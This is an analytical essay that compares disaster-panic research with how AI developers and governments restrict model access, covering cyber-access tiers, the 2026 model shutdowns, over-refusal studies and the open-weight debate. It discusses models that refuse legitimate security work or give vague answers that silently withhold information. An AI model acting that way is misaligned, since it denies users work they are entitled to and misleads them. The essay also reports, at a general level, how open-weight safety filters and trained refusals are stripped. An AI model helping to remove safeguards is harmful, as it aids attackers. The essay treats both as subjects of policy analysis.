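During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, power company representatives failed to tell the public, and even government officials, how serious the situation was. According to Clarke, they were trying to "ease the level of panic and concern". Before 2000, when many people expected computers to fail because of how they stored dates, the head of the president's commission on the problem came to worry more about public overreaction than about computer failures.

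*Psychological disaster myths in the perception and management of mass emergencies* (Drury, Novelli and Stott) gives further examples. FEMA restricted information about preparing for chemical and biological attacks because it feared panic. Managers of buildings and events in Britain use code words such as "Inspector Sands" to alert staff to a fire without telling the crowd. This is reasonable in that most fire alarms are false or are tests, and staff can check before they empty a building, but the people inside lose time if the fire is real.

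The idea is also common in fiction. Palladium's *The Myth of Panic* (2021) traces a standard plot to the 1950 film *Panic in the Streets*, in which the hero wants to hide an approaching catastrophe from the press and people of New Orleans. In later films of this kind, experts race to solve the problem in secret, and if they fail, the public riots.

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, urged residents to go about their lives, and later said he had aimed to avoid panic. Such explanations deserve some suspicion, because an official who underestimated a virus has an obvious reason to say afterwards that the reassurance was deliberate. Officials probably use fear of panic as an excuse more often than they act on it, though nobody has measured either.

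Secrecy can also make later warnings less effective. The US Army assured people living near its chemical weapons stocks that no chemicals could escape while it destroyed the weapons. When mustard gas and the nerve agent sarin did escape, the Army said there had been no danger. Clarke cites University of Arizona researchers who found that many people did not trust the Army's promises, and warns that residents may not believe the Army in a real emergency.

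These officials mostly withheld warnings that people could have used to protect themselves, whereas an AI developer that blocks instructions for making sarin is withholding a means of causing harm. The disaster cases give no reason to think that blocking such instructions is a mistake. They are much more relevant to a developer or government that conceals what a model can do, or how it has failed, for fear that the public might overreact.

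### What surveys of officials found

Case studies usually start with decisions that went badly, so they can't show what officials in general believe. A few researchers have surveyed officials directly. The sociologist Henry Fischer and a colleague, Drain, reported in 1993 that local emergency directors in a Midwestern state believed that disasters cause panic and leave victims helpless, but also that survivors usually behave altruistically. David Alexander reported in 2007 that the trainee emergency managers he surveyed in Italy were more sceptical of disaster myths than a comparison group of American students, but both groups agreed that panic and looting were natural reactions to disaster. The two groups differed in nationality as well as training, so training may not explain the gap.

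Drury and colleagues ran a more detailed survey of 448 people in Britain. The respondents were police officers, civilian safety professionals such as emergency planners and coastguards, football stewards, students and other members of the public. They rated statements from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly), with 4 as neutral. The table gives average scores for some of the views the survey measured.

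| View | Police (115) | Safety professionals (46) | Stewards (120) | Public (89) | Students (78) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds panic in emergencies | 4.07 | 3.86 | 5.77 | 5.30 | 5.42 |
| Civil disorder breaks out | 4.17 | 4.36 | 4.79 | 4.95 | 4.45 |
| Survivors help one another | 4.79 | 5.04 | 4.67 | 4.91 | 5.00 |
| Authorities need to use coercion | 3.95 | 4.02 | 5.63 | 4.89 | 4.26 |
| Officials should restrict information | 2.76 | 3.00 | 3.75 | 3.47 | 3.38 |
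| Experts should have exclusive control | 4.91 | 4.99 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 4.70 |

Police and safety professionals were neutral on whether crowds panic, while stewards, students and the public clearly agreed that they do. All five groups opposed restricting information, and the police opposed it most strongly. This is hard to reconcile with the view that uniformed officials are eager to withhold information from the public.

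Police still agreed with several of the ideas behind the myth, including that emotion overwhelms reason in a crowd and that fear and rumour spread by contagion. They also agreed that the emergency services are less prone to panic than the crowd, though the general public believed this even more firmly. Every group also thought that survivors help one another. People seem able to believe both that crowds panic and that survivors help, perhaps because they picture a different moment for each.

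Across the whole sample, people who believed in the myths tended to favour harsher management. Belief in civil disorder accounted for 23% of the variation in support for coercion, and belief in mass panic for 19% in support for restricting information. Both links are moderate, and the first may partly reflect the survey's wording. One of the two coercion statements began with "The tendency of crowds to panic means that we need a strong response", which anyone who doubted that crowds panic would find hard to agree with, whatever they thought of coercion.

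The sample also has weaknesses, because the researchers recruited many of the professionals through training events and sympathetic colleagues, and the members of the public through friends, clubs and a football forum. Respondents who said they had experienced mass emergencies answered no differently from those who had not, but only 183 people answered that question. The survey also measured what people said they would favour, which may differ from what they would do when facing a frightened crowd.

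### A common belief and unequal power

The surveys fit poorly with the theory of elite panic. Police scored lower than the public on belief in panic and disorder, but they should have scored higher if elites were especially inclined to think badly of the public. Stewards, who were part-time workers with no professional safety qualifications, supported coercion most strongly.

A defender of the theory could reply that the people surveyed were not elites. The surveys covered emergency managers, police officers and stewards rather than mayors, governors or ministers, whereas Nagin was an elected politician. Politicians usually have less emergency training than the police, so they may hold the same beliefs as the general public. That would explain the official response to Katrina without a separate theory about elites, but none of these surveys tested it.

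The consequences of the belief depend on who holds it. Residents who expect looters may arm themselves or refuse to evacuate, which can get them or someone else killed. A mayor who expects looters can redeploy 1,500 police officers in an evening, and reporters treat a rumour as confirmed when a mayor repeats it. Officials' power is therefore reason enough to scrutinise their assumptions, even if those assumptions are no worse than anyone else's.

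The same reasoning applies to the companies and governments that control access to AI models. A critic needs to show only that they have acted on a mistaken estimate of public malice, not that they are unusually contemptuous of ordinary users. Public support for a restriction wouldn't show that the estimate was right, since members of the public can badly misjudge one another.

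## What rules on access to AI models say about users

AI developers put much of what they assume about the public in writing, which mayors rarely do. They publish rules for how their models should treat people and conditions for access to the strongest versions. These documents are better evidence of those assumptions than guesses about an executive's private opinions, although a company that distrusted its customers would have reason not to say so.

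### Rules for how a model treats people

OpenAI trains its models to follow a public document called the Model Spec. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) has a section headed "Assume best intentions", which tells the model to assume that users have goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being". If a user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids an answer, the model should normally comply. It should never ask about intent to decide whether to refuse. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) still cites this section, and the summary of an August 2026 update in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions no change to it.

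The Model Spec gives the example of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. If a user simply asks for its volume, the model should calculate it. If the user wants help building the bomb and asks for the volume to buy enough explosive, the model should refuse, even though the answer is the same. The rule depends on what the user has said, so it requires no estimate of how many users are bombers, but it stops only those who reveal their plans.

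Other limits apply to everyone. The model may not explain how to build a bomb, however good the user's reasons. OpenAI explains that the model "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use". Its argument combines this sorting claim with the severity of a bombing. When less is at stake, OpenAI is more permissive. It lets the model translate or tidy up most kinds of sensitive text that a user supplies, because someone who already has the text gains little from a translation. This argument is about marginal risk, the harm added beyond what existing tools and information already make possible, and it applies equally to good and bad users.

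The model is required to assume that users have good intentions, but this rule doesn't cover the whole company. OpenAI runs automated monitoring for breaches of its policies, and after a human review it may tell the police about an imminent threat of serious violence.

Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave, reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. Claude usually can't check who it is talking to, so the constitution asks it to imagine the whole range of people who might plausibly send a given message and choose the reply that would be the best policy for all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to hurt people. Claude can answer other requests even if most senders mean harm, because the possible damage is small or the benefit to everyone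 else is large.

The first half of that rule rests almost entirely on the severity claim. The second half is very different from the looting myth, since an official who believes the myth treats a large number of bad people as reason enough to act, and Anthropic doesn't. But the exercise still requires Claude to guess who is asking, and it has no count of actual senders to check the guess against. If it imagines too many poisoners behind a question about household chemicals, it will refuse too often, so the prevalence claim can affect its answers without anyone making that claim, and even though nobody at Anthropic holds a low opinion of the public.

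Written rules are also an imperfect guide to what models do. OpenAI says that the models it sells don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 queries that set the principles in such documents against one another, and found thousands of cases where the principles conflicted or allowed more than one reading. Their examples of typical principles include "assume good intentions" and "stay within safety bounds", which could conflict when a user asks about poisons.

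### Project Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber

These rules are hardest to apply to hacking, because a person fixing a software flaw and a person exploiting it may need the same help. Anthropic first responded by withholding its best model for this work from the public. In April 2026 it gave the unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to roughly 50 organisations through Project Glasswing so they could search their own software for flaws. Nolan (2026) reported the launch in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*. In June Anthropic added about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. The public got no access to Mythos Preview, though people benefit when a partner repairs software they use.

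Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) justifies the restriction with two claims, neither of which implies that many users are hostile. First, Anthropic estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Second, it says it lacks safeguards strong and precise enough to stop attackers from misusing such a model without also obstructing defenders, and it knows of no other developer that has them.

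The severity claim is weaker than the 100 million figure suggests, because the figure counts people who depend on a partner's software and doesn't measure how much more likely an attack becomes if the public can use Mythos. Anthropic also expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need tools this strong. In June about 200 organisations had them, or roughly one in a thousand at best.

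OpenAI took a different approach with Trusted Access for Cyber. It released its models widely with tight safeguards, then loosened the safeguards for people it had vetted. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a software flaw that is already public. When an ordinary user asks for a working demonstration of the attack, GPT-5.5 refuses and offers something safer, such as a program that checks whether a system has the vulnerable version. For a vetted defender, the same model writes the demonstration but won't run it against a live website. Another version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, will also run it. OpenAI says it trained this version mainly to be more permissive and didn't intend it to be significantly more capable, so the company is restricting permission more than skill.

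Vetted defenders still can't get help with stealing passwords, deploying malware or breaking into other people's systems. OpenAI says that wider access requires "stronger confidence in who is using the model", which systems they are targeting and whether anyone has authorised the work. The stated concern is again how to tell legitimate users from malicious ones, which better identity checks could eventually address.

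OpenAI split the programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers in August, according to its *Changelog*. Blue is for most defensive work, and Red is for authorised attacks that test a system's defences. Individual adults can apply for Blue, but ordinarily only organisations can get Red. OpenAI may ask applicants about their identity, employer, security skills and planned work. For individuals, it also checks for extra account security and hardware security keys, which are small devices that prove who is logging in.

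OpenAI considers risk when it decides whom to admit, but it also considers "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This second criterion measures usefulness, so a harmless hobbyist could fail it without OpenAI suspecting them of anything.

Approval does less for individuals on the newest models. In late November 2026, Blue approval still reduced refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI reserved reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra for organisations with Red approval. An independent researcher who had passed an identity check therefore normally faced the same safeguards on that model as somebody who had never applied.

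### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's equivalent scheme, the *Cyber Verification Program*, had a single level of access until an update on 6 October 2026 replaced that level with three tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main work it allows | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
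| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised break-in tests, developing attack tools | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised break-in tests of critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None set |

An individual must show a physical passport, driving licence or similar document and describe their security work, and may also have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, they must also confirm that they run background checks and control their staff's devices, and prove their expertise. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old and two testers with recognised certificates. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. In most cases it also keeps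 records of what approved users do, to look for misuse.

Every tier prohibits extortion, election interference, physical damage, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock services offline, along with "any request with stated malicious intent". Users on the free plan can't join the programme, but people outside it can still use the public models to review code, fix known flaws and sort through security alerts.

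Some of these conditions, most obviously background checks, are meant to identify untrustworthy people, but many others concern competence or legal authority. Anthropic also requires organisations to replace the digital keys to their accounts at least every seven days, which helps if a thief copies an honest customer's key but would not stop a malicious customer.

The scheme is more open to individuals than OpenAI's in one important respect, because Defense Access includes the Mythos models. A lone researcher with a paid plan and a passport can apply to use models that only about 200 organisations had access to in June.

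### The restrictions of June 2026

While these programmes were still developing, the US government introduced restrictions of its own. Officials had worried since earlier in the year, when Anthropic warned that malicious hackers could use Mythos's skill at finding flaws to attack critical networks. In June President Trump signed an executive order on vetting the most advanced models for national security risks for up to 30 days before release. O'Brien reports that the order described participation as voluntary and that the framework was still incomplete late that month.

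On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with added protections, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that Fable passed some high-risk questions about hacking and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also offered the less restricted Mythos 5 to organisations that already had Mythos Preview.

Within days the government issued a directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model, whatever their intent. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, probably because it had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, and millions of people lost access.

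Of these measures, the directive most resembles the uneven suspicion that black residents of New Orleans faced after Hurricane Katrina, because it divided people by group. But governments have long used export controls to keep technology from rival states, and an official can support such controls without believing that the typical foreigner is a criminal.

Then, on Wednesday 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about the coming release of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Winnipeg Free Press (2026). OpenAI gave the model a limited release that Friday, and hours later Anthropic announced the return of Mythos 5 to a small group of customers.

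Fable 5 stayed offline, although Anthropic had presented it as the safer version of Mythos. This makes more sense if officials were worried more about who would use the software than about what it could do, since they could check a short list of Mythos customers but not everybody who might use Fable.

OpenAI's reasons for caution were the government's request and its own concern that GPT-5.6 Sol might pose unforeseen risks in combination with other tools, which is a tentative claim about severity. The company said the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks and didn't cross its own risk threshold. It also said that government approval of this kind should not become "the long-term default".

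Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bipartisan bill to regulate AI, objected that the administration was "deciding company by company" who got the newest model, without any law or oversight. Her objection is to arbitrary power, and it would stand even if the government had judged every excluded user correctly. Stamos, the Stanford cybersecurity expert who had seen no new risks in Fable, gave his impression, not based on a survey, that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed there was a factual basis for shutting it down. If publicly available models, some of them Chinese, did carry the same risks, the directive took a tool away from harmless users while determined attackers could use those other models.

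David Sacks, an investor who co-leads the president's council of technology and science advisers, blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who he said had "spiked the cortisol level" in Washington by describing Mythos as a cyber weapon. Sacks granted that there was some truth in the warning. In his account, one group of powerful people frightened another, and the public was barely involved. That would fit Clarke and Chess's idea of elites who themselves panic better than it fits a disaster myth. But Sacks was hardly neutral, since Anthropic was suing the administration in a separate dispute. Officials who worry about a real capability also aren't necessarily panicking.

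OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 Sol to ChatGPT users on 9 July, thirteen days after the restricted launch. Anthropic released Mythos 5 more gradually. On 21 August it added the model to Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, and announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). By October it was offering later Mythos models through the Cyber Verification Program.

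The government's list of approved customers was short-lived, but the companies now routinely vet customers themselves. Thirteen days without an attack would prove very little, so the case for a delay of that length must depend on what reviewers learn about the model while everyone else waits.

### What harmless users lose

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Both companies accept that their models do this. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative when it launched Fable 5, so the model would refuse some legitimate security work. Anthropic warns that even for approved members of its verification programme, the model may refuse work their tier allows, but the company gives no figure for how often this happens.

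Researchers usually measure over-refusal by collecting harmless requests that sound alarming and counting how many a model rejects. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites several such tests. They are useful for comparing models, but they can't show how often an ordinary person meets a mistaken refusal, because most people seldom ask anything that resembles the test questions. That would require knowing the share of real harmless requests that a safeguard blocks, which developers are best placed to measure. Even a small share would mean many mistakes, because harmless users greatly outnumber the rest.

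Zheng and colleagues studied how people react when a model refuses their requests. They recruited 480 people online and asked each to judge eight exchanges with a chatbot. Each exchange came with a motive for the participant to adopt. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be a humorist compiling a light-hearted book, or might want material to use against a particular group. The chatbot then answered fully, refused without explanation, refused with an explanation, suggested something related, or gave a vague answer without the useful details. Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and frustration.

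The motive made almost no difference to the ratings, which depended most on whether the reply matched what the participant had expected. People liked full answers best, even when they were playing someone malicious. Among the replies that didn't fully answer the question, they preferred the vague answer, which cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

These results suggest that people mind being blocked more than being wrongly suspected, since participants with innocent motives had more reason to feel insulted but reacted much like the others. However, the participants were playing roles, and nothing depended on the answer. A security engineer whose company is under attack might mind a false accusation more.

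The popularity of the vague answer is also a doubtful guide to policy. Zheng and colleagues define it as a reply that seems cooperative but withholds information without saying so. A user who gets one may not realize that better information exists, much like a crowd that hears only the coded call for "Inspector Sands". A flat refusal irritates users more, but they at least know to look elsewhere.

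The rules burden independent security researchers most. The burden is moderate for the defensive tiers, which require an identity document, a paid plan or a hardware key, and a wait of perhaps two days. Some researchers will object to handing over a passport, particularly those who publish under a pseudonym. Neither company lets individuals apply for the tiers that cover offensive work, so someone working alone would have to join or found a firm to get access, however talented and honest they are.

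Large organisations can get access in other ways. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that access to models had become a competitive advantage in the security business. It also pointed out that selective access lets AI companies keep dangerous skills away from criminals while still making money from those skills. A restriction may therefore be partly a commercial decision, in which case it is even weaker evidence of what the company thinks of ordinary users.

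### The case for buying time

Defenders of these rules can say they assume that a few people would do great damage, not that the public is malicious. They want the people who repair software to get a head start on those few. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as strong as Mythos within six to twelve months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. The Glasswing partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws. If attackers were going to get such tools anyway, it was sensible to let the owners of important software use them first.

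This is a good argument, and it identifies a real difference from New Orleans, where Nagin took help away from residents to protect property. Glasswing gave the new tool first to organisations whose failure would hurt the most people. The argument's strength depends on how long the head start lasts and what defenders do with it. Finding a flaw protects no one until it is fixed, and Anthropic says that checking, reporting and fixing flaws is now the bottleneck. The head start would end early if a rival released a similarly capable open-weight model. If Stamos was right, defenders never had a head start with Fable 5.

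Restrictions justified by a need for more time should also loosen eventually, and for some models they have. Access to GPT-5.6 Sol expanded from 20 customers to the public in under two weeks, and individuals can now apply for access to Mythos. But each stronger model comes with a new restriction, so people outside the approved organisations may always be waiting for the latest one.

Disaster research suggests that an access programme may underestimate how much the public can help if it admits individuals later than institutions and to fewer functions. This could be true even if the programme is fair about how much harm people intend. In the disasters that sociologists studied, ordinary residents did much of the searching and rescuing. Volunteers also maintain a good deal of the software that everyone depends on, and independent researchers find flaws in it. Both companies make some provision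 for these volunteers and researchers.

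## What the open-weight debate assumes about downloaders

If OpenAI vets a security researcher and later finds that it misjudged them, it can close their account. A developer who has published a model's weights can't withdraw access from someone who has already downloaded them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) points out that the developer also can't see how people use the model, because users can run it on their own machines.

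Removing the safeguards can take very little effort. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports that anyone could disable the safety filter on Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by deleting a single line of code. Trained refusals are harder to remove, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small number of harmful training examples can undo them, and that an attacker can get the model itself to write the examples. Whoever does this can then post the altered copy for people who lack the skill. Some of the framework's contributors work for Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models and so has an interest in playing these problems down.

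In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved case by case, but someone leaked them a week later, as Seger and colleagues recount. Vetting protects a downloadable model only while every approved person keeps the weights private.

The claim that nobody can separate harmful users from harmless ones in time is strongest for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues write that a release reaches every kind of actor at once, "with no mechanism to admit some actors and exclude others". So the developer has to form a view of everyone who might ever obtain the file, and of what the worst of them could do with it that they can't do already.

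### GPT-2 and the abusers who did not appear

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and released only the smallest of its four versions. It feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media. It released the next two versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

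*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI looked for misuse during those nine months. The company divided possible abusers into three tiers: low-skilled people, programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as those backed by states. It then watched public forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. Some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, but they seemed to understand little of the technology, and OpenAI found nobody writing code to do it. The discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI attributed the discussion to press coverage of its own announcement, which would mean that its warning had briefly drawn potential abusers' attention to the model.

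When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman and colleagues conceded that OpenAI had overestimated a danger from the public, writing that the threat from less skilled actors was "not as immediate as we previously thought".

OpenAI's findings on the misuse of GPT-2 are weaker evidence about people's intentions than the finding that disaster victims seldom loot. Almost anyone in a flooded street can climb through a broken shop window, so when few people do, that is evidence of what they want. Some people on the forums apparently wanted to misuse GPT-2 but didn't know how. OpenAI also couldn't see much of what skilled groups were doing, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. It published its findings along with the full model, so they cover only the smaller versions that were already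 public.

The fear of what the model could do was reasonable. OpenAI reported that in a test by Cornell University researchers, 72% of one group found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had helped select the GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had built their own copies of GPT-2, so its caution can't have kept the technology from every capable team.

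OpenAI delayed the release partly to practice handling high-stakes research. Its policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need examples of how to handle such research, and that the company had to create them where none existed. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, approved of the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". A company that holds back a model for practice may not think badly of the public.

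GPT-2's release can't show how people would treat a strong model, because GPT-2 was of so little use to criminals. Even a spammer would have struggled to get consistently convincing messages from it without close supervision. The release does show that a developer can overestimate how many amateurs are ready to misuse a model, and that watching what they do can correct the estimate.

### How much a release adds

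Assessing a model's marginal risk is a way to avoid guessing about people's intentions. If a model adds nothing to what a criminal can already do, it doesn't matter how many criminals download it. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing this risk. An analyst should name the threat and who is behind it, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, look for evidence that open models add to the risk, ask how easily new defences could deal with the added risk, and state the remaining uncertainties.

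They applied these steps to seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of the analyses incomplete. The incomplete analyses often failed to compare open models with existing sources. An open model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the internet. Two of the team, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, concluded in Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* that, at least for language models, "panic around their open release is unwarranted". They judged image generators differently because people were already using open ones to make sexual images of real people without consent.

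Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete study isn't evidence of safety. Their framework also can't account for dangers nobody has thought of, and it doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits.

The US government reached a similar position in July 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, or NTIA (2024), considered restricting open weights, promoting them, or monitoring them while keeping the ability to act. It chose monitoring and advised against restrictions "at this time". NTIA itself acknowledged a weakness in this policy, which is that evidence justifying a restriction might appear only after models with the dangerous ability already existed. A government can't recall a published model the way it can recall a faulty car, so it could then only prepare for the consequences. Restricting without evidence is also a problem, because a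 government could always imagine a worse model, and by that standard OpenAI might never have released GPT-2.

The choice of baseline also matters. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, even if each one looks acceptable. A developer who compares each new model only with last year's open models may correctly find a small increase in risk every year while the total risk keeps growing.

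David Atkinson, a former in-house lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, rejects this whole line of argument. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025), which is mostly about copyright, privacy and other law, compares it to a chemical company excusing its pollution because others have already polluted the water. The comparison assumes that open models add to the harm, which is the point in dispute. Another polluter makes the water dirtier, but a model that repeats a Wikipedia article may give a poisoner no new information. Atkinson's point about cost and scale is stronger. Developers spend heavily on these models because they produce new and useful material cheaply and in quantity, and criminals would probably benefit from that too.

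Estimates of marginal risk go out of date quickly. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious users who had succeeded in using open models to find software flaws automatically, and they rated the added risk as low. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. *Model Panic*, a commentary from the American think tank R Street Institute, reports that in 2026 two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, ran older open-weight models on the same software that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had searched and got comparable results. Searching where another model has already found flaws is presumably easier than searching without that lead. Still, R Street concludes from the result, probably correctly, that restricting one model doesn't stop people from getting the same ability from another.

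The same result weakens the claim that open models add little. If curious researchers can use models that anyone can download to find serious flaws, so can thieves. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argued in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". That is no longer a safe assumption for hacking. Whether it is safe for biology depends largely on trials that compare what people can do with and without a model.

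### Good majorities and rare successes

Much of the case for openness appeals to the decency of most people. "Most people are not Bad Guys," Howard writes, and most will use powerful models to create and protect. Howard also draws on disasters, citing the sociologists' work on elite panic and quoting Solnit on the Mexico City earthquake to argue that elites wrongly assume ordinary people need controlling. But the comparison takes up one paragraph of a long essay, and Howard doesn't examine whether findings about earthquake survivors apply to people who download software.

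The leading opponents of openness base their case on how severe the harm from a few people could be, and don't dispute that most people are decent. Seger and colleagues say that the pool of people with the talent and computing power to misuse a very capable model is "relatively small". They worry that it is growing, because more people are learning the skills and running a finished model costs far less than training one. In 2023 a person could rent enough computing power to run the largest Llama 2 model for about $4 an hour. Finding a single critical flaw might be enough to disrupt important infrastructure, and Atkinson says bad actors "need to succeed only rarely".

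Atkinson's own examples of rare success, though, are mostly fraud, damaged self-esteem, violence and lost trust. These harms are serious, but a single fraud is not a catastrophe, and societies tolerate some telephone fraud rather than ban telephones. For harms of that size, how many people commit them matters a great deal, so anyone who wants to restrict a model because of them needs to estimate how common misuse is. Neither Atkinson nor Seger and colleagues offer such an estimate.

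Howard's stronger argument is that a large honest majority can use the same models to find and respond to threats. Whether this works depends on the kind of attack. Seger and colleagues draw on work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who asked when publishing something helps defenders more than attackers. Publishing ordinary software usually helps defenders, because programmers can fix flaws fairly easily and automatic updates distribute the fixes. With AI models, fixes are slower and less complete, and a malicious user has good reason to refuse a safer version. Seger and colleagues tentatively conclude that openness favours attackers more in AI than in software.

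That conclusion seems too broad, because a model's flaws are only part of the problem. If someone uses a downloaded model to attack a hospital's computers, thousands of other downloaders may already have used it to find and fix the weakness. Well-meaning downloaders can do far less to stop a disease if someone uses the model to make a pathogen. The fact that most downloaders are honest is therefore a better argument for releasing a model that is good at security work than one that is good at virology.

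AI developers are not the only ones who can prevent misuse. AI Frontiers points out that banks can block suspicious payments and that suppliers of synthetic biology services can control what they sell. Tse and colleagues agree that a society's defences should affect what developers release, so a model that is too dangerous today might be acceptable to release once every DNA supplier screens its orders. They add that this works only if defences improve faster than the models.

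A developer can also avoid judging downloaders by removing hazardous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which such models resisted later attempts to train the dangerous knowledge back in and did no worse on unrelated tasks. However, an attacker can still supply the missing information from elsewhere while using the model, and the filtering withholds that knowledge from honest virologists as well as terrorists.

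### If not the public, who?

Howard's main argument is that restricting access to model weights would leave the strongest models with people who have great resources or few scruples, while everyone else gets a filtered version. Someone with the full weights can do far more than someone who can only use a filtered service, so if AI becomes extremely powerful, people who want money or power will try hard to get the weights. Because weights are only numbers and easy to copy, some will bribe, blackmail or steal to get them. Others will train their own model, which in 2023 cost perhaps $100 million, well within reach of a large company or most governments.

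A policy-maker who asks whether the public can be trusted with a model should also ask whether a few companies, their governments and anyone who steals the model from them can be trusted more. AI Frontiers makes an economic version of this argument, warning of "digital feudalism" in which workers and small businesses rent essential tools, which they can't inspect, from a few firms.

The usual reply is that a few companies are easier to watch than millions of strangers. Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 paper arguing for restriction, told the Carnegie Council that this was perhaps the most convincing argument for corporate control, but added, "I don't know that I buy that argument." She sees a problem both with control by a few firms and with control by "the wrong people."

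Publishing weights may also do less to spread power than Howard hopes. Atkinson argues that open models haven't broken the dominance of large companies. Seger points out that an attacker often needs only the weights, while researchers who want to understand how a model was developed also need its training code and other records. A company that publishes only the weights may therefore withhold what these researchers need without hindering an attacker.

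Still, events in June 2026 support Howard's worry about control. R Street says the US government found a "kill switch" when it forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Nobody could have done the same to a model already on people's own machines. A release can't be undone, which makes it dangerous but also protects honest users from a government or company that changes its mind.

These arguments place the burden of proof differently. AI Frontiers would permit powerful open models unless confident evidence showed an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures couldn't reduce. It accepts that open models are easier to misuse and may be impossible to withdraw. Seger and colleagues would withhold some very capable models, at least initially, and let outside auditors and researchers examine them in the meantime. The permanence of a release favours Seger's rule when the possible harm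 is catastrophic, but it is a weak reason to withhold a model whose worst likely use is spam.

A rule can also prevent open release even if no one involved has a view of downloaders. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, gives the example of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most advanced models to carry out duties after release, such as monitoring, that are impossible to perform on copies they don't control. A legislator might have voted for it with only large companies in mind.

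### Chinese models and the reach of national rules

On 13 June 2026, a day after the US government forced the two Anthropic models offline, Z.ai (Zhipu) released GLM-5.2 with weights that anyone could download. R Street says it performed within one percentage point of the leading American models and cost about a fifth as much. Within weeks, security researchers found it close to those models at discovering software flaws, and hackers on Russian-language sites were discussing how to remove its safety controls. OpenAI had also found people discussing misuse in 2019, but GLM-5.2 was a model that a skilled criminal would want.

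A government that restricts its own country's models keeps an ability from attackers only until a foreign developer publishes a similar model. Nobel and colleagues cite figures from October 2025 that put open models about three months behind closed ones on average. Three months may help defenders, but it wouldn't keep a dangerous ability from spreading. The restriction also falls hardest on people who follow the rules. As R Street argues, a developer in Nairobi who loses an American model will use a Chinese one. A criminal would presumably do the same.

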